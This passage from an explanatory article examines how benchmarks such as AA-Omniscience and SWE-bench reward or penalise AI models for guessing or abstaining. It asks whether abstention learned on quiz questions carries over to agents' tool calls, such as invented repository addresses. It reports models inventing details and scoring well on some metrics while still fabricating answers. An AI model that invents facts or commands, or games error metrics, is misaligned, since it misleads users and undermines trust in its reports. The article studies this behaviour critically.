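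Those unanswered cases may be concentrated in particular groups. The retriever selected none of the 217 patients with only one or two recorded findings, although its answers were correct for 19.4% of them, compared with 24.0% of patients with eight to eleven findings. An agent with a similar rule might never answer questions about packages with little documentation, even when it has the right answer.

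### How current models trade accuracy against errors

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test that penalizes wrong answers, with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health and software engineering. The main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which is the penalty rule with t = 0.5. Only four of the first 40 models scored above zero, and the best scored 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*.

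Scores have risen a lot since then. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the results page of the company that runs the test, the top score is 54, even though the October 2026 version dropped questions that had become too easy. The published scores imply the following results for two of the leading models:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Unanswered or partly right | Accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
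| Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | 59% | 5% | 37% | 93% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Max) | 68% | 22% | 10% | 76% |

Claude Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly than any other model on the page, but Gemini 4 Carbon makes far fewer errors. Gemini scores higher if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about half the credit for a right one. With the 9-point penalty for a 90% threshold, Gemini would average about +0.18 points per question and Claude about −1.3, although the scores might change if the questions included that penalty.

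Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate, which is a model's wrong answers as a share of all the questions it doesn't get right. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest, at 4%, and Claude Fable 5.1's works out at about 69%. A low rate doesn't require much knowledge, since a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. In an earlier set of results, MiniCPM5-1B, a model with one billion parameters, had the lowest rate, at 1%.

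At least one prominent ranking now gives credit for avoiding errors. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about language models, reports that accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of Artificial Analysis' overall index and avoiding hallucinations another 5%. If the index adds the weighted percentages, guessing would raise the score of a model with Gemini 4 Carbon's results only when the model was more than about 58% confident.

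The published results group questions by field and programming language, not by how rare their subjects are. A model could therefore score well by abstaining on difficult questions in general and still invent details about obscure packages. This is a concern because the Apertus models learned to decline most questions about fabricated names but gave false answers about real entities no less often than before.

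### From answering questions to calling tools

A model can answer a question with "I don't know", but a command to clone a repository needs a full address. To avoid guessing the address, an agent has to do something else, such as search, ask the user or stop. Training a model to abstain on quiz questions rewards the words "I don't know" and may not teach it to take any of these actions.

Common tests of coding agents don't encourage abstaining either. SWE-bench gives models problems in real software to fix and checks whether their changes pass a set of tests. Kalai and colleagues point out that it scores a wrong fix the same as an admission of uncertainty. Some newer tests penalize invention. In the version of Harvey's legal benchmark that Artificial Analysis runs, an agent's work gets no credit if it contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every other requirement.

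An agent that can search has a reason not to guess, even under right-or-wrong grading. In the Cursor CLI tests, agents that searched named the right repository 93.4% of the time, so searching earns an average of 0.934 points, compared with 0.05 for a guess with 5% confidence. With a 9-point penalty for wrong answers, searching earns 0.934 − 0.066 × 9, or 0.34 points, which is still better than abstaining unless the drawbacks of searching outweigh those 0.34 points. The agent again has an incentive to guess when a search finds nothing or the grading also rewards speed.

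The evidence so far gives little reason to assume that a model that abstains when answering questions will also abstain when writing commands. Even among ordinary questions, Gemma-4-12B declined far more often about people than about cities, and whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched for librepods depended on the wording of the user's request. These results come from different models and tasks, so they don't isolate the effect of switching from an answer to a tool call.

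A direct test would ask a model who owns each of several obscure projects and, separately, ask it to clone them. The model would also need a tool for asking the user, since without one it might fill in an address just because the command requires it. If it answered "I don't know" to the question but put an invented owner in the command, its training to abstain would not have carried over to commands.
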